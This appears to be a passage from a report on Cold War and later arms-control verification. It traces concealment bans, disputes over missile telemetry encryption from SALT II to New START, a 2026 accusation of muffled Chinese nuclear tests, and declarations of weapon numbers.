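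American negotiators had anticipated the problem. On May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, their delegation made a unilateral statement stressing the importance it attached to the ban, particularly for submarines that were fitting out or in their berths. In effect, they accepted that the Soviet Union would build hulls indoors but wanted a clear view of each submarine once it was in the water. That would have been enough for counting, since every submarine eventually has to leave its yard. But the statement was not part of the agreement, and Graybeal warned the senators that such statements do not bind the Soviet Union and that Soviet silence does not mean consent.

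### The complaint of 1975

In 1974 American analysts saw a substantial increase in concealment around Soviet strategic weapons programs. According to the State Department's report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted, none of it prevented the United States from verifying the 1972 agreements. The worry was that concealment would keep increasing until it prevented verification.

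Before a complaint reached the Soviet side, American intelligence agencies compared what they had seen with the text of the agreements, an interagency group judged whether there was a question worth raising, and the President decided whether to raise it. The complaint then went to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in Geneva, where one American and one Soviet commissioner met, each with a deputy and advisers. Neither could outvote the other, and there was no judge. A complaint ended only when the practice stopped, when an explanation satisfied the side that had complained, or when that side dropped the matter.

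The United States raised its first compliance complaints at a special session it had requested, which ran from January 28 to February 13, 1975. The Defense Department described the exchange over concealment in a paper drafted in reply to a letter from Senator William Proxmire. In the White House memorandum *SALT Compliance*, Connor (1976) passed on President Gerald Ford's comment that the paper "may answer responsible critics".

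The American side gave three examples of what it called an expanding pattern:

- concealment at missile test ranges, which analysts connected with flight tests of a new mobile ICBM
- a cover that hid equipment at a range for testing missile defenses
- covers over hull sections of missile submarines under construction

The American side asked the Soviet Union to stop. The Soviet side replied that none of the examples violated either agreement and that there was no expanding pattern. It added that its submarine builders were working as they had in the past and that American shipyards also made extensive use of covers.

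Legally this was a fairly strong answer. Hiding the tests of a mobile missile did not violate the Interim Agreement. If the shipyards had used their covers before 1972, the exemption protected them. The cover at the missile-defense range was probably the best American example, because the ABM Treaty limited each side to 15 launchers at test ranges and banned mobile systems altogether, so hidden equipment there could matter. But the Defense Department paper acknowledged that none of the concealment had hindered verification of any specific provision.

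The American side did not need to prove a violation, however. It could also raise ambiguous situations in the Standing Consultative Commission, including a trend that might one day defeat verification. This let American officials object before verification was impaired and without accusing anyone of cheating.

During the talks, American analysts concluded that some of the earlier practices had ceased and that the pattern had stopped expanding. The United States closed the discussion in April 1975. Its commissioner said it would keep watching and would not reopen the subject if Soviet conduct stayed within the agreements. The public accounts do not identify which covers the Soviets removed. The submarine yards evidently kept their covers, since critics were still complaining about them three years later.

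### The net over a test silo

In early 1977, American satellites photographed a large net over a missile silo that crews were converting at a Soviet test range. The net mattered because the 1972 negotiators had agreed that neither side would significantly enlarge its silos, and analysts could not measure a silo they could not see.

The United States first raised the issue of a Soviet net over a silo in the SALT II talks, where the two delegations were already discussing concealment. It argued that covering a silo could make its dimensions harder to check and damaged confidence regardless of what was underneath. The Soviet Union maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but then removed the net.

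The Heritage Foundation suspected that the range was Plesetsk, where Soviet crews had tested the mobile SS-X-16 missile, and suggested that the Soviets may have removed the net because they had finished the tests they wanted to hide. American officials could not rule this out. The net came down after the complaint, but the timing does not establish why.

### American shelters over Minuteman silos

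The Soviet Union also complained to the SCC about the shelters that American crews put over the silos of Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate complaint Moscow ever brought there.

Until 1972 these shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. The Air Force then brought in prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for a program to harden the silos against attack. According to the Defense Department paper, crews needed them to keep curing concrete at the right temperature and to protect certain welds. Between four and twelve stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather. The United States had more than 1,000 silos, so the shelters hid at most about one in a hundred at a time.

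Moscow complained through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the SCC in January 1975. It argued that the shelters hid work on the silos from Soviet satellites and that the United States should stop using them immediately. The United States answered that the shelters were meant to protect against the weather and that it had no intention of hiding anything.

This reply was based on purpose, whereas the Soviet defense of the submarine yards was based on past practice. The United States would have had trouble making the same argument as the Soviets because, although it had used shelters before 1972, the new ones were almost four times as large as the biggest old ones. The Defense Department dated the larger shelters to 1972, the State Department to 1973. A Soviet lawyer could fairly have called them a new practice, though an American lawyer could have replied that the practice was putting shelters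 over silos and only the size had changed.

In early 1977, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impede verification, the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. They were still about twice as large as the biggest shelters of the 1960s. The Soviets said the reduced shelters still hindered their satellites, and the Americans replied that they had always complied and that no further action was necessary.

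The dispute ended only when the shelters became an obstacle to SALT II, which would set a separate limit on launchers for missiles with MIRVs. Each side therefore had to be able to tell those launchers from the others. The Minuteman III carried MIRVs, but the Minuteman II did not. In November 1978 the Soviet delegation complained that it could not tell the silos of the two missiles apart and that shelters made the problem worse. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, a month before the treaty was signed.

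### Successful pressure or tolerated cheating

Buchheim summed up the record for the senators by saying that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or the United States had learned something that eased its concern. In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had examined the SCC's proceedings, credited the commission with a real success, finding that the United States had halted the expansion of concealment by pursuing the issue vigorously there.

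The same committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all of its existing concealment and possibly add more. It also noted that SALT II would permit measures short of "deliberate concealment" that could still impede monitoring. Permitted changes in Soviet practices could therefore make the United States less confident in its counts of Soviet weapons.

Critics thought the administration was excusing cheating. Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense, argued in Reader's Digest that the Soviets had repeatedly and flagrantly violated their agreements. The Committee on the Present Danger, a private group whose founders included the former SALT negotiator Paul Nitze, campaigned against the new treaty. Everard records that its leaders took part in 479 broadcasts, press conferences, debates and other public events between 1976 and the end of 1979.

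The Heritage Foundation made the most careful version of the charge. It asked whether the absence of an "expanding pattern" meant that the United States was tolerating existing concealment. It conceded that the Soviet Union had not directly violated the agreements, but argued that the exemption had let Moscow make the verification provisions practically worthless. It thought a side that hides something should have to prove that it is hiding only permitted activity.

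Graybeal replied that Laird had stretched the facts. Graybeal knew of no Soviet violation of the agreements themselves and only one clear breach of the procedures the SCC had drawn up, a missed deadline for dismantling old launchers. But the government would have trouble winning this argument in public, because neither commissioner could publish the SCC's proceedings without the other's consent. Senator Edmund Muskie warned that people tend to believe a specific accusation when nobody gives a specific answer. The Defense Department had already admitted in its 1976 paper that keeping the facts within a small circle had probably fed rumors.

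The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The Heritage Foundation was right that most of the covers stayed up, but they stayed because the negotiators had agreed to allow them. "Practically worthless" was too strong, since both the net and the Minuteman shelters came down after complaints. The Senate committee's claim that pressure halted the expansion is plausible but hard to prove. The expansion ended within months of the American complaint, but some of the concealment accompanied a particular missile's flight tests and might have ended with them anyway.

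The committee's finding also covers only concealment that American satellites had detected. Everard quotes the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

### How later treaties changed the wording

An agreed interpretation attached to SALT II, which FAS prints with the treaty, defines deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". This settles the question about roofs in favor of the narrow reading. Even a deliberately built cover counts only if the government built it to hinder verification, so accusers still faced the same problem of proof.

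Another interpretation extended the ban to missile testing, including any concealment of which missile belongs to which launcher. SALT II needed this because of its counting rule, under which every launcher of a given type counted against the MIRV limit if one launcher of that type had fired a missile with MIRVs. The other side therefore had to see which launcher fired each missile. The interpretation also ruled out the Soviet argument of 1977 that the agreement did not cover tests. The parties exempted devices such as decoys, which missiles release to confuse defenses, even though they may also confuse the radars that observe a test. A separate interpretation dealt with the dispute over coded test signals.

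The rule on silo shelters went furthest. The parties agreed not to cover ICBM silos with shelters that impede verification, and they left out the word "deliberate". The rule therefore banned such shelters even if they were meant only to keep off rain. The parties also described the rule as an addition to the general ban, so the general ban's exemption for current practices probably did not apply to it.

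SALT II may also have weakened the ban elsewhere by repeating the exemption for "current" practices, since a practice that was current in 1979 need not have been current in 1972. Read literally, the new text would have protected any submarine cover put up between the two agreements. The treaty never entered into force, so the two governments never had to argue about this reading.

The INF Treaty and the two START treaties dropped the word "deliberate." They also replaced the general exemption for current practices with lists of the kinds of cover each side may use.

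| Agreement | Does the hiding have to be deliberate? | What the parties may still cover |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Yes | Whatever their current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices already covered |
| SALT II, 1979 | Yes, except for shelters over ICBM silos | Current practices, as in 1972; anti-missile penetration aids in tests |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No | Missiles in deployment areas during normal training, maintenance and operations |
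| START I, 1991 | No | Missiles at ICBM bases; strategic weapons under shelters against the weather |
| New START, 2010 | No | Nearly the same as START I |

Accusers therefore no longer had to reconstruct what the other side was doing in 1972. They only had to show that a cover impeded verification and was not on the list. This partly met what the Heritage Foundation had asked for, since the state using the cover now had to find an exception that fitted it.

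START I made generous exceptions, however. SALT II would have banned silo shelters that blocked a satellite's view, but START I allowed weather shelters for strategic weapons in general, as well as covers at ICBM bases. This was probably because inspectors could by then visit a missile base and look under the roof, so satellites no longer had to see everything there. At test ranges, START I still barred the parties from hiding a missile or its connection with its launcher.

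### A muffled nuclear test

A satellite can see a roof even when it cannot see what is underneath. Some methods of concealment leave much less to observe, and the United States recently accused China of using one.

In February 2026, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, American officials accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons. The suspected tests were very small. Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that American and Chinese officials later discussed the accusation in confidential talks in Geneva, New York and Casablanca.

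According to the accusation, China also muffled, or "decoupled", its explosions. Engineers do this by setting off a device in a large underground cavity instead of packing it tightly into rock. The hot gas spreads into the empty space before it presses on the walls, so the blast shakes the rock less and distant seismometers record a much weaker signal. If the device is small enough, the signal may look like a mining blast or disappear among ordinary tremors.

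China says it has not conducted a nuclear test since 1996. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run China Daily, presents the thirty-year moratorium as proof of the country's restraint and reliability. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* (Rombach and Wirth, 2026), an analysis for the German research institute SWP, treats the accusation as unconfirmed.

If China did muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a cavity, no concealment ban now in force covers the muffling. The American-Soviet treaties never bound China. China has signed but not ratified the CTBT, which is not in force and contains no general concealment ban. States that have signed a treaty are generally supposed not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, but here that principle would apply to the explosion rather than to the use of a cavity to muffle it.

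The 1972 formula would work badly for a test ban even if China had accepted it. A cavity that weakens seismic signals does impede verification of a treaty provision by NTM, but the accuser would also have to show that China had dug or chosen the cavity to hide the blast. States also test underground to keep radioactive material from escaping, and a government that had always tested in tunnels could call the tunnel a current practice. The START wording would remove the dispute over motive, but it would cover every mine and storage cavern large enough to muffle a small explosion, so the negotiators would need a long list of exceptions.

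In 1977 American officials could complain about the net without knowing what was under it, because the net was in plain view. With a muffled nuclear test, an accuser generally has to establish that there was an explosion before it can say that someone muffled it. Under a ban on all nuclear explosions, the explosion is already a violation, so the charge of concealment adds little. A concealment ban would help mainly if satellites detected the digging of a large cavity, with its heaps of excavated rock, before any test.

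American officials have instead been trying to detect such explosions more reliably. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, set off conventional explosives underground. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear blasts. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) says the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that China is alleged to have carried out.

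The administration is also pressing Beijing to agree that each country may visit the other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

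## Missile telemetry, from limits on encryption to exchange

A missile test gives outsiders far more to detect than a muffled nuclear explosion, because a foreign state with a good, well-placed receiver can record the missile's telemetry and study it unless the engineers encrypt it. The 1972 ban on deliberate concealment did not mention radio signals, and from the mid-1970s until 1991 Washington and Moscow disagreed over whether, and how far, the ban limited encryption.

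### What a test flight reveals

A test missile usually sends its measurements over 40 to 60 channels, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Many of these measurements interest only the designer. A treaty monitor mainly wants to know how fast the missile accelerates, how quickly it burns fuel, when each spent stage drops away and when it releases its warheads.

An analyst can use these measurements to work out the missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can send toward a target. The 1979 SALT II treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*) defines throw-weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles that hold the warheads, the dispenser that aims and releases them, and the decoys and other aids for getting past defenses. A missile with a large throw-weight may be carrying fewer warheads than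 it could.

The calculation relies on the fact that, under the same thrust, a missile that has lost half its mass accelerates twice as fast. Suppose that a missile's last stage burns 50 kilograms of fuel a second for 100 seconds at steady thrust, while the acceleration that its instruments record rises from 20 to 60 meters per second squared. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

1. The stage burned 50 × 100 = 5,000 kilograms of fuel.
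2. The acceleration tripled, so the missile ended the burn with one third of its starting mass.
3. The fuel was therefore the other two thirds. The missile weighed 7,500 kilograms at the start of the burn and 2,500 at the end.
4. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is the remaining 1,500.

The number of warheads shows up a little later in the flight. After the last stage falls away, the dispenser carries the warheads onward with a small engine of its own. Each release makes the dispenser lighter, so the same engine accelerates it more. With an engine thrust of 3,000 newtons and six warheads of 150 kilograms each, and ignoring the little fuel that this engine burns, the readings would be:

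| Warheads still aboard | Mass (kg) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,500 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1,350 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1,050 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 900 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 750 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 600 | 5.00 |

An analyst who sees six steps knows that the missile released six heavy objects. A light decoy would barely change the reading.

Encrypting even one channel can undermine this analysis. Radar can measure a missile's acceleration but not its fuel flow. Without the fuel flow, the analyst in the example knows only that the mass fell to a third of its initial value, because a missile twice as heavy with twice the thrust would accelerate in the same way. Even a 100-kilogram error in the estimated mass of the empty stage would change the throw-weight estimate by nearly 7 percent.

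A small error in estimating a missile's dimensions or weight could lead to a wrong judgment about compliance with SALT II. The treaty allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of ICBM, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from that of an existing type. Checking two other limits also depended on telemetry. During a test, a missile could not make more release maneuvers than its permitted number of warheads, even if it released nothing on some of them. If an existing type of missile carried one warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half the throw-weight, presumably to leave no room for a second.

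### The encryption rule of 1979

The Soviet Union began encrypting some missile telemetry channels in the mid-1970s. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, an article from the time of the SALT II talks, the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission and the encryption stopped for a while.

For several years, American negotiators' instructions forbade them to mention telemetry, because the subject touched on secret American listening capabilities. They pressed instead for limits on "deliberate concealment measures" in general, until a Soviet negotiator used the word "telemetry" and opened the subject for discussion.

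By then the coding had resumed. In July 1978 Soviet engineers tested the SS-18, their largest missile, and sent much of its telemetry in code. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, reports that American negotiators tried and failed that fall to win a ban on such coding. In late December Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed on a compromise in Geneva. On December 21, around the time of their meeting, Soviet engineers tested another SS-18 and coded its data.

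The compromise became a common understanding attached to Article XV of SALT II. Each side may choose how to transmit telemetry, and may encrypt it, but neither may engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information" when the denial "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". A designer could therefore encrypt the temperature of a component, but not the fuel flow if the other side needed it to check throw-weight. The text does not list which channels had to stay unencrypted.

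Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the American delegation, thought the rule was worthless. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he calls it a "Catch 22" because the Soviets promised not to encrypt information that the treaty's provisions covered, then refused to include the provisions that the Americans wanted. He lists the rule among the concessions that kept him from supporting the treaty.

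This criticism fits the bargaining of December 1978 better than the treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed six months later. The treaty limits throw-weight, release maneuvers and warhead weight, and each limit gave the United States grounds to object to coded data. Rowny also recalls that the American position was "No encryption, period", whereas the Washington Post reports that the United States never proposed a complete ban because its negotiators believed the Soviets would refuse one. But Rowny was right that the rule left a great deal to interpretation. American negotiators conceded that deciding when coding was extensive enough to impede verification was a "judgment call".

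The rule also made complaints risky for the monitoring state. To show that encrypted data impeded verification, the United States had to explain which limit it could not check and which measurements it lacked. The Soviets could then infer what American receivers and radars were still collecting, and could encrypt the channels the United States most needed. Complaining about the net over a missile silo in 1977 had revealed far less, since everyone already assumed that a satellite could see a net.

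The Carter administration tried to get around this by citing a whole test instead of particular channels. In January 1979 it told Moscow that the coding in the December 21 test was an example of what the new rule would ban. Some officials complained to Burt that Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, was exaggerating the importance of the data and delaying the treaty. The example gave the United States a precedent without revealing which data it needed, but the signed text does not mention it.

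### The SS-25 and the end of SALT II

The Soviet Union reportedly increased its encryption of missile telemetry sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American SALT II delegation, offered the "subjective view" that Moscow did so after the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty and would only avoid undercutting it as long as the Soviets did the same. Another possible reason is that Soviet designers were about to test several new missiles and had more to protect.

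In 1982 the Soviets began testing the SS-24, which they declared as their one permitted new type. Early in 1983 they began testing the SS-25, a truck-mounted, single-warhead missile that they described as a modernized version of the 1960s SS-13. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency disagreed, putting the SS-25's throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. By June 1986, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger counted 72 deployed SS-25s and called each one a violation.

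Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. The error would have had to be large, because the SS-25 could pass as an SS-13 only if its throw-weight was at most 1.05 times the older missile's, and the American figure was 1.5 times.

According to American officials, the Soviets encrypted more of the telemetry from the SS-25 than from any other missile. The Heritage Foundation put the encrypted share of its test data at more than 90 percent, and a senator's list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record gave 95 to 100 percent for Soviet telemetry. Both sources were strongly critical of Moscow. The share also does not settle the legal question, because encrypting a single crucial channel could break the rule, while encrypting nine tenths of the data could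 be legal if everything needed to monitor the treaty remained readable.

The difficulty built into the rule became acute in the SCC. *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange, drawing on a secret American report from 1984. The Soviet commissioner denied that engineers had concealed data on an SS-25 test, then asked the Americans to specify what information they could not pick up. They refused because the answer would have shown the Soviets the limits of American collection systems. The commissioner also said that both sides "have no strict obligations" under SALT II, since it was unratified.

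The Soviet Union, accused of withholding necessary data, could reasonably ask which data were necessary, but the answer would also have been valuable to Soviet intelligence. The Americans therefore had to refuse whatever the Soviet motive, and without an answer the commission could not get much further.

The evidence favors the American charge that the coding impeded verification. Akhromeyev's defense of the SS-25 makes the Soviet position on coding harder to believe. If the Americans had misjudged the missile's throw-weight, coded test data were an obvious cause, and the Soviet government would not disclose the true figures. This argument is not conclusive, because part of the disagreement concerned the much older SS-13. The charge is weaker legally than factually, because SALT II never entered into force and would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway.

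The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) describes U.S. agencies as "highly fractured" over their plans for the commission's October 1985 session, but they all agreed to pursue telemetry and the SS-25, and agreed on how to do it.

President Reagan gave the Soviets more time in June 1985. On May 27, 1986, he announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II or the expired Interim Agreement. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, gives a continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason, and cites the second new missile and the "almost total encryption" of telemetry. The United States stayed within the treaty's numerical limits until November 28, 1986, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

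Abandoning the treaty did not make Soviet telemetry easier to read. According to the same directive, Soviet coding was still hindering American monitoring. The United States could no longer object to the coding under the treaty's rule, because it had abandoned that rule.

### START I opens the broadcasts

The negotiators of START I avoided the question of which data the other side needed by opening nearly all of them. Article X, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, sets out the main duties, and the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) adds the details. For each flight test of an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile, the testing state had to do the following:

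1. Take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. The tester chose what to measure and how to transmit it.
2. Avoid any activity that denied the other side full access. The treaty named encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams, and capsules that store data for engineers to recover after the flight.
3. Hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, within 65 days of the test. The original deadline was 50 days.
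4. Explain how to read the tapes. The tester described the layout of the data and identified the measurements needed to determine acceleration, the separation of stages and the release of warheads.
5. Supply an acceleration profile, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared.

A ban on encryption alone would have been easy to evade, because a tester could send data in a narrow beam that reached its own ground station but missed a foreign one, or store the data in a capsule instead of broadcasting it. The treaty also barred the tester from using a reentry vehicle to broadcast data about the rocket stages or the dispenser. Otherwise, the tester could have moved that data into a signal that the protocol did not require it to explain.

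Testers could choose what to measure, but they could not avoid providing the profile by declining to measure acceleration. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a tester that had made no relevant measurements still had to provide a profile based on its engineering estimates. The analysis says the profile would help the other side work out throw-weight and count real and simulated warhead releases. In the invented example above, the first release raises the acceleration by 0.22 meters per second squared, which a profile of the required precision would show.

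The tester did not have to label the fuel-flow data. Analysts probably needed such labels less than before, because START I required each side to exhibit its missiles so that the other could confirm their declared characteristics. An analyst who knows a missile's weight can infer much more from acceleration alone.

A tape could fill gaps where a foreign receiver had lost the signal, and a recorded broadcast could reveal that a tape had been altered. The protocol therefore required some broadcasts from a warhead even on flights where the tester was allowed to store part of the warhead's data in a capsule.

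If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the receiving side could send a notice, and the tester had 45 days to explain or provide new copies. The receiving side could make this complaint without having to reveal what its own antennas had recorded. Each side also had to demonstrate its playback equipment and let the other buy it, so that both could play the tapes.

Negotiating START still carried some risk of revealing American collection capabilities. In November 1990 White House staff asked the intelligence agencies which features of Soviet signals they wanted the treaty to specify. The National Reconnaissance Office's reply, *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990), recommended that the Soviets at least keep their current transmitter power and signal characteristics so that American satellites could still intercept the telemetry. Asking for current practice reveals less than specifying a minimum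 power level, which would hint at how sensitive the receivers are. Article X of the treaty sets no minimum power.

START I did allow some secrecy, mostly about warheads. Each side could use capsules or codes on up to eleven flight tests a year, and no more than four of these could involve the same type of missile if that type had flown with a dispenser. A test that used both methods counted as two. The permission covered only part of the data:

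- Capsules could hold only a warhead's measurements from the part of its reentry when hot, electrically charged gas surrounds it and blocks radio signals. The American Minuteman II could store warhead data throughout its flight, because the United States had designed it that way and a redesign would have been expensive.
- Codes were allowed on tests of retired and former types of missile, and on two tests a year of one existing type. The tester had to name that type and could not switch until it retired the missile. Only data from the front section, after it had separated from the rest of the missile, could be in code.

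Neither exception covered the stages or the dispenser, so the data an outsider needs to estimate throw-weight and count releases remained accessible. Under the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, a government could not publish data it received in the exchange unless the parties agreed otherwise.

START I did not enter into force until December 1994, but both governments announced that they would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming their telemetry in late November 1991, 120 days after signing.

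### New START shares one launch a year

New START replaced the general duty with an exchange of telemetry on an equal number of launches by each side, up to five a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported New START, said that telemetry had been needed under START I to help monitor Russian missile development and make sure that Moscow did not add warheads to existing types of missiles, but that those purposes no longer applied.

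START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and banned tests with more, so counting the releases during a test gave direct evidence about compliance. New START instead counted the warheads actually mounted on each deployed missile, which inspectors could check at the base, and it did not limit throw-weight. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates concluded that "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty."

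The new rules gave the testing state far more discretion. Under the treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Defense Department, a state that might share the data from a launch had to announce its radio frequencies in advance and leave the signal open and uncoded. On every other launch, it could use any method to deny access. Neither side would share data from a reentry vehicle, and the exchange could not begin until the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission had agreed how much of each flight to cover.

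The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2*, signed in February 2012, covered the flight from the ignition of the first stage to the command that separates the dispenser from the last stage. In the invented example, the other side would receive data from the last stage's burn but nothing from the table of warhead releases. The tester had to describe the format of the data, but it had to identify only the separation command by name, so it did not have to say which measurements were acceleration and which were fuel flow.

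The parties agreed to exchange telemetry on far fewer launches than the five a year New START allowed. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, issued yearly from 2012 to 2019, provides each time for data on one launch by each side from the previous year, or eight launches each in total. START I had required tapes for every flight test.

The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, objected early on that sharing data from a single launch would set a bad precedent for later talks while Russia was building and deploying several new missiles. Its prediction about the number was correct. The loss to verification was smaller than the objection implied, because the shared data was no longer used to check New START's limits. The United States mainly gave up a regular look at how new Russian missiles performed. The equal-numbers rule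 probably suited Moscow, since a state that tests many new missiles reveals more if it must share data from every flight.

The exchange also required a new agreement each year, which made it easy to stop. According to SIPRI, President Vladimir Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia then refused to meet in the commission, so the two sides could not agree on the number of launches to cover. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) announced on June 1 that the United States would provide no telemetry either, and noted that the treaty did not require the United States to share data unilaterally.

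When New START expired in February 2026, little changed for telemetry, because each side could already encrypt any launch data it did not intend to share.

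## Data exchanges and measures that make weapons visible

Telemetry helps analysts judge what a type of missile can do, but not how many a state has deployed. To estimate the number, they count launchers in satellite photographs. This count is a minimum because it leaves out launchers that were under a roof, in a tunnel or on the road when the satellite passed.

Photographs also don't show what a launcher contains. In 2021, several teams of non-governmental analysts found hundreds of new ICBM silos in northern China within two months (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025). The Chinese government keeps the size of its nuclear force secret, so outsiders could count the silos but didn't know how many held missiles. From 1979 onward, Washington and Moscow tried to reduce this kind of uncertainty about each other's forces by declaring how many weapons they had, and later where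 they kept them, and by agreeing to make some of them easier to see.

### What a declaration adds to a photograph

Suppose that a treaty allows each side 100 mobile missile launchers and that one side declares 90, with the number at each site. On a clear morning the other side photographs every site it knows about. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Site | Declared | Seen |
|---|---|---|
| North base | 40 | 34 |
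| South base | 30 | 33 |
| Repair plant | 20 | 11 |
| Forest clearing | None | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 83 |

An analyst learns from the photographs alone that the state has at least 83 launchers, which is within the limit. That count is also consistent with the declared total of 90. The problems appear only when the analyst compares the sites one by one.

Six launchers are out of view at the north base, which is normal, since they may be indoors or on patrol. At the south base the analyst counts three more launchers than the state declared. The state may have understated its force or moved three launchers there without reporting it. The analyst may also have mistaken three training vehicles for launchers, in which case the analyst can use the declaration to correct the photographic count. The five launchers in the forest are a more serious discrepancy, because the state declared none there.

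The state could answer that all eight unexpected launchers had come from the north base and the repair plant, where 15 were out of view. If the treaty required it to report each move, the other party could check that answer against the reports. If the state had not reported the moves, it would have broken the reporting rule, even if its total was correct.

A declaration does not reveal weapons that nobody has photographed. If the state also kept 15 launchers in an unnoticed tunnel, it would have 105, and the table would look the same. But the declaration would make the secret harder to keep, because a photograph of one launcher leaving the tunnel would be evidence that the state had lied. Without a declaration, the photograph would only add one to the analyst's count. Declared locations also save satellite time, because analysts can check the known sites quickly and use the remaining time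 to search elsewhere.

### Agreed totals and visible differences in SALT II

Under the Interim Agreement each side had to rely on its own count of the other's launchers. For SALT II the two delegations agreed on a memorandum that listed totals in ten categories. Its text, which appears alongside the American *Statement of Data on the Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), gives these main figures for November 1, 1978:

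| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 576 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Launchers and bombers together | 2,284 | 2,504 |

SALT II would have capped the combined total at 2,400 initially, then at 2,250 from January 1981. On these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 34. At the signing in June 1979, each side declared its current numbers in a separate statement. The Soviet totals had not changed, but Soviet launchers for missiles with MIRVs had risen from 704 to 752 in less than eight months.

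The two delegations signed the November figures jointly, so each accepted the other's numbers. American officials are unlikely to have signed a Soviet figure that their satellites clearly contradicted, which suggests that the two sides' counts were close. But the list gave no locations, and in the invented example a declared total would not have revealed the extra launchers at the south base or in the forest. The parties were to report changes at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), but this duty never took effect because the treaty never entered into force.

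In one case the negotiators classified launchers by location. The treaty text held by FAS counts every ICBM launcher around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, toward the limit on missiles with MIRVs. Presumably satellites could not reliably tell the silos there apart.

Aircraft raised a similar difficulty, because the same basic airplane can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. SALT II therefore relied on functionally related observable differences, meaning visible features that indicate whether an airplane can perform a heavy bomber's mission. A missing bomb bay would qualify, but a painted stripe would not, because it does not affect what the airplane can carry and a crew could quickly paint over it.

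The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev airplanes as tankers, although the type otherwise counted as a heavy bomber. It agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The parties also agreed to treat the submarine-hunting form of the Tupolev-142 as a different type from the Tupolev-95 bomber.

They set a weaker test for existing bombers that might carry long-range cruise missiles. The owner could distinguish a B-52 with such missiles from one without them by any externally observable difference, even one that didn't affect what the airplane could do. Such a difference makes counting possible, but the monitoring side has to trust that the owner has applied it to the right airplanes.

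The treaty extended the idea to silos and submarines. Any launcher that a side later built or converted had to have a design that let outsiders see whether it was for missiles with MIRVs. The rule did not apply to existing launchers or to programs already under way, so it would not have resolved the Soviet complaint of 1978 about telling Minuteman II and Minuteman III silos apart.

The parties "may take, as appropriate, cooperative measures" to make aircraft differences easier to verify, but this phrase did not require them to do so. In a joint statement signed on the same day, Carter and Brezhnev accepted that verification of future limits should also use such measures where appropriate.

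### Displays on request and the New START system

START I made some cooperative measures compulsory. Under Article XII, either side could ask the other to display weapons for its satellites. The other side then had to show the truck-mounted launchers in areas the requesting side named, with their shelter roofs open, and the bombers at a named air base, except any it could not readily move. The displays partly made up for the view satellites lost because START I allowed cover at ICBM bases.

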